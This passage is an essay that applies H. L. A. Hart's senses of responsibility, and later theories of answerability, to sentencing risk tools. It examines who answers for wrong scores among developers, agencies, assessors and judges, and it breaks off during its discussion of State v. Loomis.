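# Who answers when a sentencing risk tool is wrong: Hart's role responsibility and liability applied to courts, agencies and developers

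## Hart's four senses of responsibility and the ways a risk score can be wrong

A risk tool is a statistical or machine-learning instrument that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or to miss a court date. Judges in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and elsewhere consult these estimates at sentencing, and some bail courts and parole boards use them too. If an estimate misleads the court, "responsible" could describe the judge, the official who filled in the form, the corrections department that adopted the tool, or the company that designed it. People who argue over which of them is responsible are often asking different questions, such as what caused the mistake, whose job it was to prevent it, or who should pay.

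The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated these meanings in a 1967 essay, which he reprinted a year later in the postscript to his book *Punishment and Responsibility*. In her chapter for Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*, Karin Boxer counts eight essays by Hart on the subject. Only the last, from 1967, attempts a full classification.

### The drunken sea captain

Hart opened with a story about a ship's captain, X, written to use the word "responsible" as often as possible. X "was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew". On his last voyage he got drunk every night, and he was responsible for the loss of the ship and everyone on it. He was rumoured to be insane, but the doctors thought him responsible for his actions. He behaved irresponsibly throughout the voyage, and his earlier career showed that he was not a responsible person. X always maintained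 that exceptional winter storms were responsible for the wreck. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligence, and a civil court found him responsible for the loss of life and property. Hart adds that X is still alive and is "morally responsible for the deaths of many women and children".

The meaning of "responsible" shifts over the course of the story. X's job was to keep the passengers safe, which is role-responsibility. He, or the storms, caused the wreck, which is causal responsibility. The two courts and the closing remark deal with liability-responsibility, legal in the courts and moral in the remark. The doctors were reporting on his capacity-responsibility, meaning whether he had the mental abilities of a responsible person. Someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. If the storms alone had sunk the ship, X would still have been responsible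 for his passengers' safety but not for their deaths. If he had been insane, he might have caused the deaths without being to blame for them.

For Hart, a role is a distinctive place in a social organisation that carries specific duties, either to look after other people or to advance the organisation's aims. He used the idea loosely enough that when two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will see to the food and the other to the maps, each has a role for the trip. But he did not count every duty of a position as a responsibility. A soldier ordered to form fours has a duty to do so, but nobody would call it his responsibility. Hart was unsure where the line fell, but his best guess was that responsibilities are the fairly complex or extensive duties that need care over a long period, whereas a simple order for a single occasion is only a duty.

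Boxer thinks Hart's guess is right but doubts that calling all duties responsibilities would do much harm. The distinction still seems worth keeping for people who work with risk tools. Typing one date of birth into a form is a simple duty, much like a soldier's forming fours in a drill. Keeping a prisoner's file accurate through a ten-year sentence is a responsibility in Hart's fuller sense, and an official can fail in it gradually, without making any one striking mistake.

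It also matters whether the duty was reasonable to assign. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt Hart's scheme to AI systems and propose criteria for this. The duty should be clear and suited to its context, the person should be able to carry it out with the support available, and it should not conflict with the person's other duties. They give the example of requiring a person to take over a self-driving vehicle instantly, which nobody could do. Similarly, judges could not carry out a duty to check a risk tool for hidden errors if the developer kept its workings secret.

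The complaint that X behaved "irresponsibly" is close to this sense. Hart explained it through roles. A responsible person, in his account, takes his duties seriously, thinks about them and makes a real effort to fulfil them. Boxer argues that this use of "responsible" is separate and honorific, but agrees that it depends on having a role. An official can be irresponsible about checking a form only if checking it was in some way part of the job.

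Causal responsibility requires only that something caused the outcome, not that it had a role to fulfil. "The storms were responsible for the wreck" means only that the storms caused it. Objects, animals, events, omissions and conditions can be responsible in this sense, as well as people. Hart noted that tense matters when we speak of a living person: "he was responsible for the deaths" means that he caused them, while "he is responsible for the deaths" means that he is still open to punishment or blame.

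A risk tool can therefore be causally responsible for a long sentence, as a storm can be for a wreck. According to Porter and colleagues, it can bear very little responsibility beyond that. Engineers can give an AI system tasks, but it cannot owe moral duties or deserve blame, because it cannot choose to act otherwise, and it cannot owe legal duties or damages, because no legal system recognises it as a person. Courts do treat companies and public departments as legal persons, and the people inside them can choose how to act.

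### Legal liability, moral liability and capacity

Legal liability-responsibility usually begins when a person breaks a legal rule and so becomes liable, under other rules, to punishment, to paying compensation, or to both. Gardner (2008) explains in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* that Hart refined this account, so that being responsible in this sense means meeting a certain range of the conditions for liability, assuming the remaining conditions hold. Most conditions in that range are psychological, such as intention. Others concern the causal link between the act and the harm, or a relationship that makes one person liable for what another does.

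Lawmakers often relax these conditions. Under strict liability, which Hart discussed as absolute liability, a person is liable without proof of a guilty state of mind. Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing to cause them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that the employer is liable because it bears the risk that an employee will cause harm, either instead of the employee or alongside them. The entry also describes wrongs that require no tangible harm, such as trespass or the unlawful possession of a firearm, so causing harm is not necessary for legal liability.

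Causing harm is not sufficient for liability either. The law must forbid that kind of conduct or attach liability to it, and the harm must be of a kind the rule was meant to cover. Some rules give a remedy for physical injury but not for economic or psychological loss. If a defendant spent an extra year in prison after a mistaken score, proving that the score lengthened the sentence would be only one step in a claim against anybody.

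A duty to pay also does not always imply that someone did wrong. Gardner gives the example of an insurer who must pay for storm damage to a house. The insurer has broken no rule, and no one else did wrong, because a storm caused the damage. Gardner would put the insurer's duty under role-responsibility.

Moral liability-responsibility means being open to blame for what one did or for the harm that followed, and sometimes owing amends. It can extend to harm that other people did. Šimo (2025) notes in *Responsibility in the Thought of F.A. Hayek*, which applies Hart's scheme to Hayek's remarks, that it is less flexible than legal liability. Lawmakers can impose liability regardless of intent, and the result is still law even if it is unjust. Blaming people regardless of intent would require changing some basic principles of morality. If a parliament ordered an agency to compensate every prisoner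 whose score contained an error, however careful the staff had been, the agency would owe the money, but the vote would not make its staff blameworthy.

Hart also distinguished moral responsibility from blameworthiness. A sane judge who knows what she is doing meets the psychological conditions of moral responsibility for every sentence she passes, including the just ones, but she can be blamed for a sentence only if it was wrong.

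Capacity-responsibility consists of the abilities to understand what law or morality requires, to deliberate and reach a decision about it, and to keep to that decision. Because these are facts about a person's psychology, they come in degrees, so lawyers can speak of diminished responsibility as well as its absence. Nearly everyone who handles a risk score has these abilities in full. A judge who cannot follow the statistics behind a score lacks information but still has capacity-responsibility. Her ignorance might excuse a mistake, or it might count against her if she could have asked for an explanation and did not.

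Hart regarded liability as the primary sense of "responsibility." The word came to cover causation and capacity because they are the usual criteria of liability, and roles because a person who fails in a role may become liable for the failure. He traced all four senses to an old idea of answering a charge, though philosophers disagree about what "answering" involves.

### Two tests of causal contribution

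Lawyers and philosophers have more than one test for whether a score contributed to a sentence, and the tests can give different results.

Under the "but for" test, an act is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test is simple and usually reliable, but it goes wrong when there is more than enough to produce the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case of two huntsmen who, independently and at the same moment, shoot and kill a third person. If either man had not fired, the victim would still have died from the other's shot. The test therefore implies that neither man caused the death, which can hardly be right.

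The rival test is called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A factor is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that factor. The first man's shot, its aim and the victim's position were together enough to kill, and would not have been without the shot, so the shot was a cause. The same is true of the second man's shot, so both men caused the death. Porter and colleagues adopt this test for AI systems, and they require only that a factor be one of the causes, without asking which mattered most.

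Sentencing often resembles the case of the two huntsmen. Suppose a judge sees a long criminal record and a high risk score, either of which would have persuaded her to choose prison. The score made no contribution on the "but for" test, because she would have chosen prison without it. It did contribute on the NESS test, because the score and the facts of the offence were together enough for prison, while the facts of the offence alone were not. A judge who later says the sentence would have been the same without the score is addressing only the "but for" test.

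In some cases, timing settles whether a risk score was a cause of the sentence. If a man swallows a lethal poison and someone fatally wounds him before it takes effect, lawyers treat the wound as the cause of death. Likewise, if a judge had firmly decided on prison before she opened the report, the score in it was not a cause of the sentence, however persuasive it would have been.

The harder problem is evidence. Supporters of NESS rely on generalisations about how one kind of event leads to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that reliable generalisations exist mainly for inorganic physical processes, and that human decisions do not follow settled patterns. Often the most anyone can say is that the reasons a person took into account were, together, enough for that person. The objection also weakens the "but for" test, which requires working out what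 the judge would have done without the score. Some theorists replace both tests with a "substantial factor" test, which makes contribution a matter of degree. This suits cases in which several fires merge and burn down a house. But it is hard to explain what a contribution is without returning to necessary or sufficient conditions, so the proposal may only delay the problem.

On any of these tests, the causes of an event can go back a long way. A doctor negligently fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive, and the child born as a result grows up and commits a murder. The murder would not have happened but for the doctor's negligence, but no court would hold the doctor responsible for it. Lawyers therefore limit how far liability extends, under names such as "proximate cause". The causal chain behind a risk score is shorter, but long enough to raise the same issue.

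### From the developer to the judge

The method is almost a century old. *Sentencing and risk assessment algorithms* (Ugwudike, 2025) compares today's tools with work on parole in the United States that Burgess published in 1928. Burgess searched the records of past prisoners for factors that seemed to be linked to success or failure on parole, tested them on earlier cases, and used them to build a tool for predicting violations.

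A developer, which may be a company, a foundation or a government office, now does much the same with more data. It trains a model on historical records to find patterns linked to reoffending. Many tools still use logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and some use newer machine-learning techniques. The factors typically include age, gender, criminal history, housing, work, education, family relationships, leisure, drink and drugs. Some tools also include attitudes and ways of thinking. People who have the factors with the heaviest weights get the highest scores. The model typically predicts reconviction within two years of completing a sentence, which is not quite the same as reoffending.

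The agency, such as a corrections department or probation service, adopts the tool and supplies its results to the courts. One of its officials, the assessor, enters each person's details. Some of these, such as the number of earlier convictions, are on file, while others, such as the person's attitude to crime, require the assessor's judgement.

The result reaches the judge in a pre-sentence report. In England and Wales, statute defines this as a report by a probation officer to help the court decide the most suitable way of dealing with an offender. According to Ugwudike, it should contain both the risk scores and the officer's own proposal for a sentence. The judge must consider all of it before deciding. Bail hearings and parole cases use different paperwork, and a parole board may take the judge's place, but they also involve people who build the tool, adopt it, fill it in and act on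 the result.

Sentences tend to match what the reports propose. Ugwudike cites British official figures for the year ending December 2022, in which courts imposed immediate prison in 89 per cent of the cases where a report proposed it. She calls for more research. The figure measures agreement with officers' proposals, which draw on more than a score, and it does not show how many of those judges would have chosen prison anyway. We would expect high agreement if judges deferred to the reports, but also if officers had learned to propose what judges were going to do.

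With so many people involved, it is hard to trace an outcome fairly to any one of them. This is known as the "problem of many hands", and Porter and colleagues think AI makes it worse. Identifying the kind of mistake that happened removes part of the difficulty.

### Four ways for a score to be wrong

"The score was wrong" can mean at least four things. In an invented example, a tool sorts people into two groups. Out of every 100 people, 30 reoffend in the lower-risk group and 60 in the higher-risk group.

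The simplest error is a wrong input. For example, an assessor might record a conviction that belongs to someone else with the same name, so the tool places the defendant in the higher group when he belongs in the lower one. The result is wrong even though the model is sound and the judge reads the score correctly. Somebody can find the error by comparing the form with the file, without any statistics. But later events may well hide it. If the same mistake were made for 100 people from the lower group, about 30 would reoffend anyway, and their high scores would look correct. When the input is a judgement about someone's attitude, there may be no file to compare it with, and it can be hard to establish even that there was an error.

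A score can also be wrong because the model is faulty, even when the form is accurate. Ugwudike describes how biased data can cause this. Developers train tools on arrest and conviction records, and in Britain and the United States Black people are vulnerable to racially biased arrests. If a developer treats those arrests as a measure of crime, the model will link the more heavily policed group with higher risk and inflate its members' scores. This can happen even if the model does not use race, because criminal history and socioeconomic status can act as stand-ins for it.

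A fault in the model rarely shows in a single case. If the agency follows 100 people from the higher group, each with a predicted 60 per cent chance of reoffending, it should expect about 60 to reoffend. The standard deviation is the square root of 100 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 4.9, so a result of 55 or 65 would be unremarkable. A result of 45 would be about three standard deviations too low, and luck alone would produce it well under one time in a hundred. An agency or a developer with thousands of records can run this check, but a judge with one defendant in front of her cannot, which is a good reason to make it part of the agency's or developer's role rather than the judge's. The check can still miss the effects of biased policing if the follow-up data are also police and court records, because the bias will distort the prediction and the outcome in the same direction, and the two may agree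 very well.

A sound score can also do harm if a court misuses it. Ugwudike stresses that a score indicates only that some people with a certain profile may reoffend, not whether a particular defendant is one of them. A judge who takes "high risk" to mean "this man will reoffend" has misread the score, which is a separate error from any in the form or the model. A court makes the same kind of error when it uses a tool for a decision the tool was not built to inform. This was one of the complaints about the COMPAS tool in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*.

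Misuse of a tool is sometimes hard to distinguish from a fault in the model. Developers have built and tested some tools on data from young men, so the tools' accuracy for women is uncertain. If the developer presented such a tool as suitable for everyone, the fault is in the product. If the developer warned against using it for women and the agency did so anyway, the agency misused it.

Ugwudike objects to more than misuse. She argues that predicting from groups makes unfair profiling of individuals more likely, and that sentencing is too serious for such predictions. If she is right, reading scores carefully will not fix the problem, and the main responsibility shifts to whoever decided that courts should have scores at all. But a judge who relies on her memory of earlier defendants is also reasoning from a group, and nobody has checked how often her expectations come true.

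The last possibility is that a sound forecast proves false. Suppose the tool correctly places 100 people in the higher group, the assessors make no mistakes, the reoffending rate of 60 per cent is accurate, and the judges understand what it means. Sixty of the 100 reoffend and 40 do not, so anyone who expected all of them to reoffend was wrong about 40 people.

Nobody could have expected to do better with only the score to go on. Predicting that none of the group would reoffend gives 60 errors. Predicting reoffending for a randomly chosen share *q* of the group gives, on average, 40*q* + 60(1 − *q*) errors, or 60 − 20*q*. This is smallest, at 40, when *q* is 1, which means predicting reoffending for everyone. More information might separate the 40 who did not reoffend from the 60 who did. If the agency ignored a better tool that was easily available, its choice of tool could be at fault,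 but the false forecasts alone would not prove that.

If one of the 40 received a longer sentence because of his score and has committed no crime since his release, the score is causally responsible for the added time. But the developer, the agency, the assessor and the judge may all have done what their roles required. If so, there is no breach to punish and nobody is to blame for the forecast. Lawmakers could still decide to compensate him, since they can impose liability without fault.

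They would have trouble finding all the people in his position, though. Someone whom a court detains before trial cannot miss the hearing, so no record can show that he would have turned up. Somebody also still needs to have reasons for the decision that a 60 per cent chance of reoffending was enough to justify a longer sentence. Whoever made that decision accepted that for every 60 people who would reoffend, another 40 would serve the extra time even though they would not have reoffended.

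## Where answerability fits in Hart's scheme

Answerability means owing a reply to someone who asks for reasons, whether or not a penalty follows. It is not among the four senses of responsibility that Hart drew from his story of the sea captain. A man who serves extra time because a sound forecast proved false can ask for the reasons even if he has nobody to sue or blame, and most people would think that somebody owes him a reply.

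The old idea of answering a charge, to which Hart traced all four senses of responsibility, is narrower. To answer, he remarked, originally meant to rebut an accusation, not to reply to a question. Someone who fails to rebut the charge becomes liable to punishment or blame, so answering is only a step in determining liability. Figueroa Rubio and Torres Ortega, in *Dos tesis de H.L.A. Hart sobre responsabilidad y castigo* (2018), quote the passage in which he connects the other senses to answering only indirectly, through liability.

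The idea that people answer to escape liability fits a defendant better than a judge. In common-law countries, nobody can normally sue or punish a judge for a sentence she passed in good faith, however mistaken it was, so she usually has no liability to escape. People still expect her to give reasons for the sentence, and an appeal court may reverse it if the reasons are bad.

### An answer before any penalty

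In *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Antony Duff (2009) holds that a person first has to answer for what they did, and becomes liable if the answer fails. For example, a woman comes home to find her parked car badly damaged, and a neighbour tells her he drove into it. She should not blame him straight away, because it might not have been his fault, but she can expect him to explain and can criticise him if he shrugs and walks off. He might justify what he did by saying he swerved to avoid a small boy, or excuse it by saying the steering failed although he had looked after the car conscientiously. If he admits he was not paying attention, she can blame him.

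A true answer can still be inadequate. Avoiding a snail does not justify hitting a car, and a steering failure is a poor excuse for a driver who never had the steering checked. A person who offers a justification or an excuse accepts that the act was his. Duff distinguishes both from a denial of responsibility, such as "Jones was driving" or "an unforeseeable fit had left me unconscious".

A judge who explains a sentence by saying that the tool rated the defendant high risk is, in Duff's terms, offering a justification or an excuse, since she passed the sentence herself. This is so even though she may sound as if she is denying that the decision was hers. The strength of her justification or excuse depends partly on what warnings came with the score and whether she read them. An agency that blames its software is much like the driver with the faulty steering. Its excuse is fair if it tested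 the software regularly and weak if it never did.

The order of the two stages affects who has to prove what. In most criminal cases the prosecution must prove both the prohibited act and the guilty state of mind before the defendant has anything to answer for. He can then raise a defence, such as duress. Some statutes make him answer sooner. Liability was strict under a British Act of 1964, so a man carrying a prohibited drug was guilty even if he reasonably believed it was baking powder. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 replaced that law and gave him a defence if he could prove that he did not know or suspect what he was carrying, and had no reason to suspect it. Duff calls this strict answerability, because the defendant must explain himself once the prosecution proves possession, but he is acquitted if his explanation is good enough.

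Critics object that innocent people should not have to prove their innocence. Duff points out that defendants already have to produce evidence of self-defence or duress. He adds that in ordinary morality, too, someone who takes another person's umbrella by honest mistake still owes an explanation. He does not conclude that criminal law should always demand one, since a citizen whose explanation fails may go to prison.

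That worry has much less force against a public agency, because an agency cannot be imprisoned and it holds the records. Under a rule of strict answerability, the agency would have to explain itself once a prisoner showed that his score contained an error. He would not first have to prove that a particular official had been careless, which he could seldom do from prison. The agency could still avoid liability by showing that it had taken reasonable care, which would be no defence under strict liability. Duff draws this distinction for criminal law, but it seems at least as useful here.

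A judge's duty to answer goes further and covers every prison sentence she passes, including the correct ones. This is because Duff's two stages begin with something that looks wrong, and locking a person up would be a serious wrong if nothing justified it.

### The ability to give an account

Gardner, an Oxford legal philosopher, thinks Hart misunderstood capacity-responsibility. He redescribes it as "basic responsibility", the ability to explain oneself by offering justifications and excuses. The explanation need not be good, but it must consist of reasons. Someone who says "The wind blew me sideways" explains an event, but does not explain themselves as a person who acts for reasons.

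In Gardner's example, A hits B, and B knocks over C. If B simply fell on C, he "might as well have been a fridge", and there is no point in asking him for his reasons. If the blow angered B and he lashed out at C, mistaking him for A, he had reasons, though poor ones, and can say what they were.

Hart would agree that B needs certain mental abilities before anyone can blame him. He treated those abilities as psychological facts that matter because morality, as people now understand it, makes them a condition of blame. Gardner replies that the ability to give reasons would matter even if nobody ever punished or blamed anyone. He argues that anyone who asks "Why should we use reasons?" is asking for a reason, and so already accepts that we should use them.

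In *The Mark of Responsibility*, an essay based on his inaugural lecture, Gardner also discusses women in England who killed abusive partners and stood trial for murder in the early 1990s. Some could have reduced the verdict to manslaughter by pleading diminished responsibility, supported by psychiatric evidence. Their campaigners wanted them to plead provocation instead. That plea was harder to establish and led to the same verdict, but it let a woman argue that her anger had been reasonable. Someone who cared only about the penalty would have chosen the easier plea. The women may have been protecting their reputations, but Gardner's explanation is that provocation is better for a woman's reputation because it presents her as someone who acted for reasons.

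A person may be able to explain themselves without having a duty to do so. Gardner places that duty under "consequential responsibility", his replacement for Hart's liability. Consequential responsibility covers the burdens that fall on somebody after a wrong. The duty to explain is often the first of these, because the others may depend on how good the explanation is. Answerability therefore involves two of Hart's senses of responsibility. A person needs something like capacity-responsibility to be able to answer, and a rule or moral principle has to require the answer.

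Gardner's account requires a judge to give the reasons she actually had. If a risk score moved her towards prison, listing only the facts of the offence does not properly explain the sentence, even if those facts would have been enough to justify it. His view of trials also suggests who should hear the explanation. He values trials partly because people have to account for themselves in public, and he would hesitate to abolish trials even if we abolished sentences and compensation. Particular people, such as a prosecutor, have a right to demand the account, but it is addressed to the world at large. Gardner is writing about the parties to a case, but a judge who gives her reasons in open court is doing something similar.

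A risk tool cannot meet the standard for answerability. Some tools can list the factors that raised a person's score, and the list may be very useful, but it gives the causes of the score rather than anyone's reasons for it. The people who chose the factors had reasons for choosing them and could be asked to give them.

An agency is a more awkward case. Gardner remarks in passing that his argument arguably does not apply to corporations, and a corrections department, like a company, is not a single reasoning person. The officials who picked a tool may have had different reasons, and some may have left. In *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, Bant asks what public law could learn from models that locate blame in a company as a whole instead of in the minds of its staff. Bant considers the question pressing partly because governments are automating core public functions.

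### Authority to make the decision

Peter Cane, a legal scholar at the Australian National University, avoids the difficulty by starting from the public office. In *Role Responsibility* (2016), he argues that the role-responsibility of public institutions rests on authority and power, not on physical and mental capacity. He adds that doing one's personal best may not be enough, and that ministers readily take credit for what others do in their name.

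If Cane is right, the judge is answerable for a sentence because she alone had the power to impose it. A court clerk might understand the statistics much better but has no power to sentence anyone. The judge remains answerable even if she does not understand how the tool works, though her ignorance may bear on blame.

An agency does not need a mind to have authority. If a statute empowers a corrections department to classify prisoners, the department is responsible for how it classifies them, and its present director may have to explain and defend a tool that a predecessor bought, without inheriting the predecessor's blame. A private developer has no such public authority, so its duties must come from somewhere else, such as its contract with the agency or the general law on careless work and defective products. The developer's staff may decide, for example, how high a score must be to count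 as "high risk", but somebody with public authority must accept that threshold before it can affect a prisoner.

Cane also divides what Hart calls liability-responsibility into "attribution", "accountability" and "liability". In their ordinary legal senses, these terms concern whose act it was, who has to account for it, and who bears the legal consequences. When an assessor mistypes a record, the law may treat the mistake as the agency's, the director may have to explain it to a court, and the agency may or may not owe anything.

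Figueroa Rubio and Torres Ortega defend Hart, upholding the primacy of liability against both Duff and Gardner. They define liability broadly, as being open to some reaction, such as punishment, criticism or even a reward, and they count being the author of an act as a form of liability. A demand for an explanation could easily count as such a reaction, and answerability would then fit inside Hart's scheme, so the dispute is partly about labels. But a judge can be open to a demand for reasons while being immune from punishment, so a broad definition would still need to distinguish between kinds of liability.

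### Which sense depends on which

Porter and colleagues turn Hart's scheme into a method for investigating accidents that involve AI. They fill in the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" for each person, institution and event. They also distinguish two kinds of moral responsibility. An outcome is *attributable* to people if they helped to cause it, could have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen it. They are *accountable*, and deserve responses such as resentment, if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care and respect they owed to others.

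Porter and colleagues then set out how the kinds of responsibility depend on one another:

| Kind of responsibility | Necessary for |
|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Legal liability and moral attributability |
| Role-responsibility (a legal duty) | Legal liability |
| Role-responsibility (a moral duty or standard) | Moral accountability |

All of these conditions are necessary, but none is sufficient. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that advises patient-safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it with blame. They think this goes too far, since blame requires more than causation. An agency could likewise admit that a wrong score contributed to a sentence without admitting fault, and investigators would learn more if it felt able to do so.

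A risk tool has no legal or moral duties, so it cannot meet the table's conditions for liability or accountability. Porter and colleagues add that nobody can transfer a moral duty to a machine. A department that bought a tool to make its classifications fairer would still have the duty to classify people fairly.

They place answering at a different stage than Duff does. They say it is reasonable to ask people for their reasons when an outcome is attributable to them, and attributability already requires control and foresight. Duff lets the question come earlier and treats a lack of foresight as part of the reply. His order suits the courts better because a prisoner usually doesn't know what the judge or the agency could have foreseen until they tell him.

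The table omits two parts of the law and of Hart's scheme. Porter and colleagues leave out capacity-responsibility because they assume that the people involved have it. This is a fair assumption about individual judges and officials, but it could hide a problem in an organisation. Everyone in a corrections department may be able to reason, yet the department may be unable to explain a score because the developer has kept the method secret. The department then lacks something close to what Gardner calls basic responsibility, even though no one in it lacks capacity in Hart's sense.

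They also deal only with criminal and civil liability, leaving out public law, which governs how public bodies use their powers. The omission matters little for the maritime accident they use as their main example, but it matters a lot in a dispute over a risk score, because the person affected may want the court to strike out the score or order a fresh decision, and may have no interest in punishment or damages. A court can often do either without finding that any official deserves blame.

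### Vicarious liability and the table

Vicarious liability is hard to fit into the table, even within civil law. Suppose an assessor carelessly enters someone else's conviction on a prisoner's form, and local law allows the prisoner to claim compensation. Even if the agency trained her well and checked her work at sensible intervals, it may have to pay because it employs her.

According to the table, the agency must have been a cause of the harm. But Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), largely the same York team, say in *What's my role?* that a person can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally. The causal condition could perhaps still hold, because Porter and colleagues require only *a* cause, and the agency did hire the assessor and give her the form. But the prisoner would have to prove that she was an employee and made the mistake in the course of her work, not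 that hiring her caused anything.

The condition about duties is harder to defend. For a negligence claim, Porter and colleagues require that the actor owed the claimant a duty and breached it. In this example, the assessor breached a duty but the agency did not. Porter and colleagues mention vicarious liability, which attributes one party's civil wrong to another, but they do not include it in the table.

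The simplest repair is to apply the conditions to the wrongdoer and then add a relationship, such as employment, that makes somebody else liable too. Gardner's definition allows this, because he counts people as consequentially responsible if some of the burdens created by a wrong are theirs to bear, whoever committed it. His examples are employers, parents and government ministers. Cane suggests that vicarious liability may be a kind of role-responsibility that people take on by agreement. On either view, the agency can owe the prisoner money without having breached any duty of its own.

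### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers fear that there will sometimes be nobody to hold responsible for what an AI does. Andreas Matthias made the best-known case for this in 2004. People normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for what a machine does because the manufacturer or operator can predict and control it. Matthias argued that when a machine keeps learning in use and changes its own behaviour, nobody can predict or control it well enough to deserve the blame. He called the result a "responsibility gap". Society could avoid the gap by giving up such machines, but he did not think this was realistic.

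Later writers have applied the term more widely. Ryan and colleagues connect it with how hard it is to ensure that an opaque system behaves safely and to specify in advance all the conditions in which it will operate. They also warn that people may blame the nearest human operator instead.

Deborah Johnson replied to Matthias in 2015 that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people decide how to design these systems and how to assign responsibility for them. Porter and colleagues object that responsibility must trace back to people and institutions unless it "can simply evaporate". This argument is incomplete, because nobody is to blame when a storm sinks a well-run ship, and that doesn't reveal a flaw in our ideas about blame. They would need to show that harm from an AI system is different, and the most promising reason is that people chose to build and use it.

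Ryan and colleagues report Munch's view that a responsibility gap can be welcome, because it may spare people unfair blame and because handing a choice to a machine may relieve them of the burden of making it. They reject this as a reason to leave gaps alone. They want to clarify who was responsible for what so that staff do not face unfair blame and organisations can learn from their mistakes.

Much of this disagreement goes away once we ask which of Hart's senses of responsibility is missing. Causal responsibility is present, since the developer, the agency, the assessor and the judge may all have contributed to the same sentence, and so is capacity-responsibility.

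Role-responsibility can have gaps, and they are often mundane. If the contract does not say who will check the tool's accuracy each year, the developer and the agency may each assume the other is doing it. A manager can close this gap by giving someone the job, along with the data and time to do it. Munch's argument gives no reason to leave the gap open, because nobody benefits when no one is responsible for an important check.

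Legal liability can have gaps too, but lawmakers can close them by imposing liability without fault. They cannot close a gap in blame that way. Munch is right that if everyone took proper care, it would be unfair to pretend that somebody was at fault.

Matthias's argument concerns blame, and it applies only weakly to most risk tools. The weights in a logistic regression stay the same from one defendant to the next until someone updates them. The developer can test how the tool performs, and a judge still decides the sentence. When blame is hard to place, the more likely reason is that several people each made a small mistake that would have done little harm alone.

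Answerability raises a different difficulty because the explanation is divided among several people. The judge can explain why she gave weight to a high score but perhaps not why the score was high. The assessor can explain the entries on the form, and the developer can explain the model but may never have heard of the defendant. If the developer will not disclose the model, the defendant gets an incomplete answer even if every official is willing to talk. The judge remains answerable for the sentence, as Duff and Cane would both hold, but she may be unable to answer well. Blaming her would not supply the missing explanation. Either someone would have to make the developer disclose more, or courts would have to stop using the tool for decisions that require full reasons.

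### Questions for the cases

It helps to settle what someone might be responsible for before asking who is responsible. Porter and colleagues distinguish the outputs of an AI system from human decisions, actions and omissions, and both from their consequences. In a sentencing case, the form, the score, the choice of tool, the sentence and the extra time in prison may all need separate treatment. For example, an assessor can be solely to blame for a false entry on the form, while the judge, not the assessor, is answerable for the sentence.

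The same five questions apply to each court case and set of rules that follows, and the answer to one question does not settle the others.

| Question | What it asks | What counts as an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who contributed? | Causal responsibility | People, organisations or tools that helped to produce the error or the decision, on the "but for" or the NESS test |
| Whose task was it? | Role-responsibility | The person or body with the duty to enter the data, test the tool, choose it or decide the case, provided they could realistically carry it out |
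| Who must give reasons? | Answerability | The person or body that others can properly require to explain and justify the decision, even if no penalty can follow |
| Who can be sanctioned? | Legal liability-responsibility | Anyone open to punishment or an order to pay, including an employer who did nothing wrong; a court that only corrects the decision has sanctioned nobody |
| Who is to blame? | Moral liability-responsibility | Anyone who did wrong and has no adequate justification or excuse, which may be several people or no one |

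## The judge's sentence: State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis's sentencing is a useful first case because nobody disputed who made the decision. A Wisconsin trial judge refused him probation after reading three high risk scores, and Loomis argued that the judge should not have considered them at all. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his argument without dissent in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

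### The plea, the scores and the sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse believed Loomis was the driver in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. Loomis said he drove the car only after the shooting. Under a plea agreement, he pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and, according to the state's *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent* (Schimel and Remington, 2016), no contest to driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three charges but had them "read in", so the judge could take them into account when choosing a sentence of up to seventeen and a half years, the maximum for the two remaining offences.

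Judge Scott Horne ordered a presentence report, which came with a COMPAS assessment. The company Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. The tool uses the criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from one to ten, for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. Loomis scored as high risk on all three. The assessment also listed 21 questions with his answers, which showed twelve arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole.

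According to a warning in the report, the scores were meant to identify offenders who would benefit from intervention and to guide the conditions of supervision. They were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether the offender went to prison. The prosecutor still told Horne that the high scores were "factors in determining the appropriate sentence".

Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk tools "suggest that you're extremely high risk to re-offend". He imposed four years for fleeing the officer and a further seven for taking the car, with six of the eleven years to be spent in prison and five under supervision.

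Horne gave other reasons. Schimel and Remington list Loomis's long record of serious offences, his patchy work history and his failure to take full responsibility. Horne also believed Loomis was driving during the shooting, which could have killed someone.

### Three arguments about due process

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that Horne's use of the scores had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He complained that the court had misused the tool and that nobody outside Northpointe could tell whether the model was sound. His *Reply Brief* (2015) in the court of appeals objected to using COMPAS at any sentencing, and accepted that the problem was not inaccurate information about him.

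Defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and Loomis argued that secrecy made it impossible to check whether the information was accurate. Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors. Loomis compared himself to defendants whose lawyers had not seen reports that the judge had read, including a man sentenced to death in Florida. The justices thought the comparison was imperfect because Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as Horne, could check his 21 answers, and could argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong.

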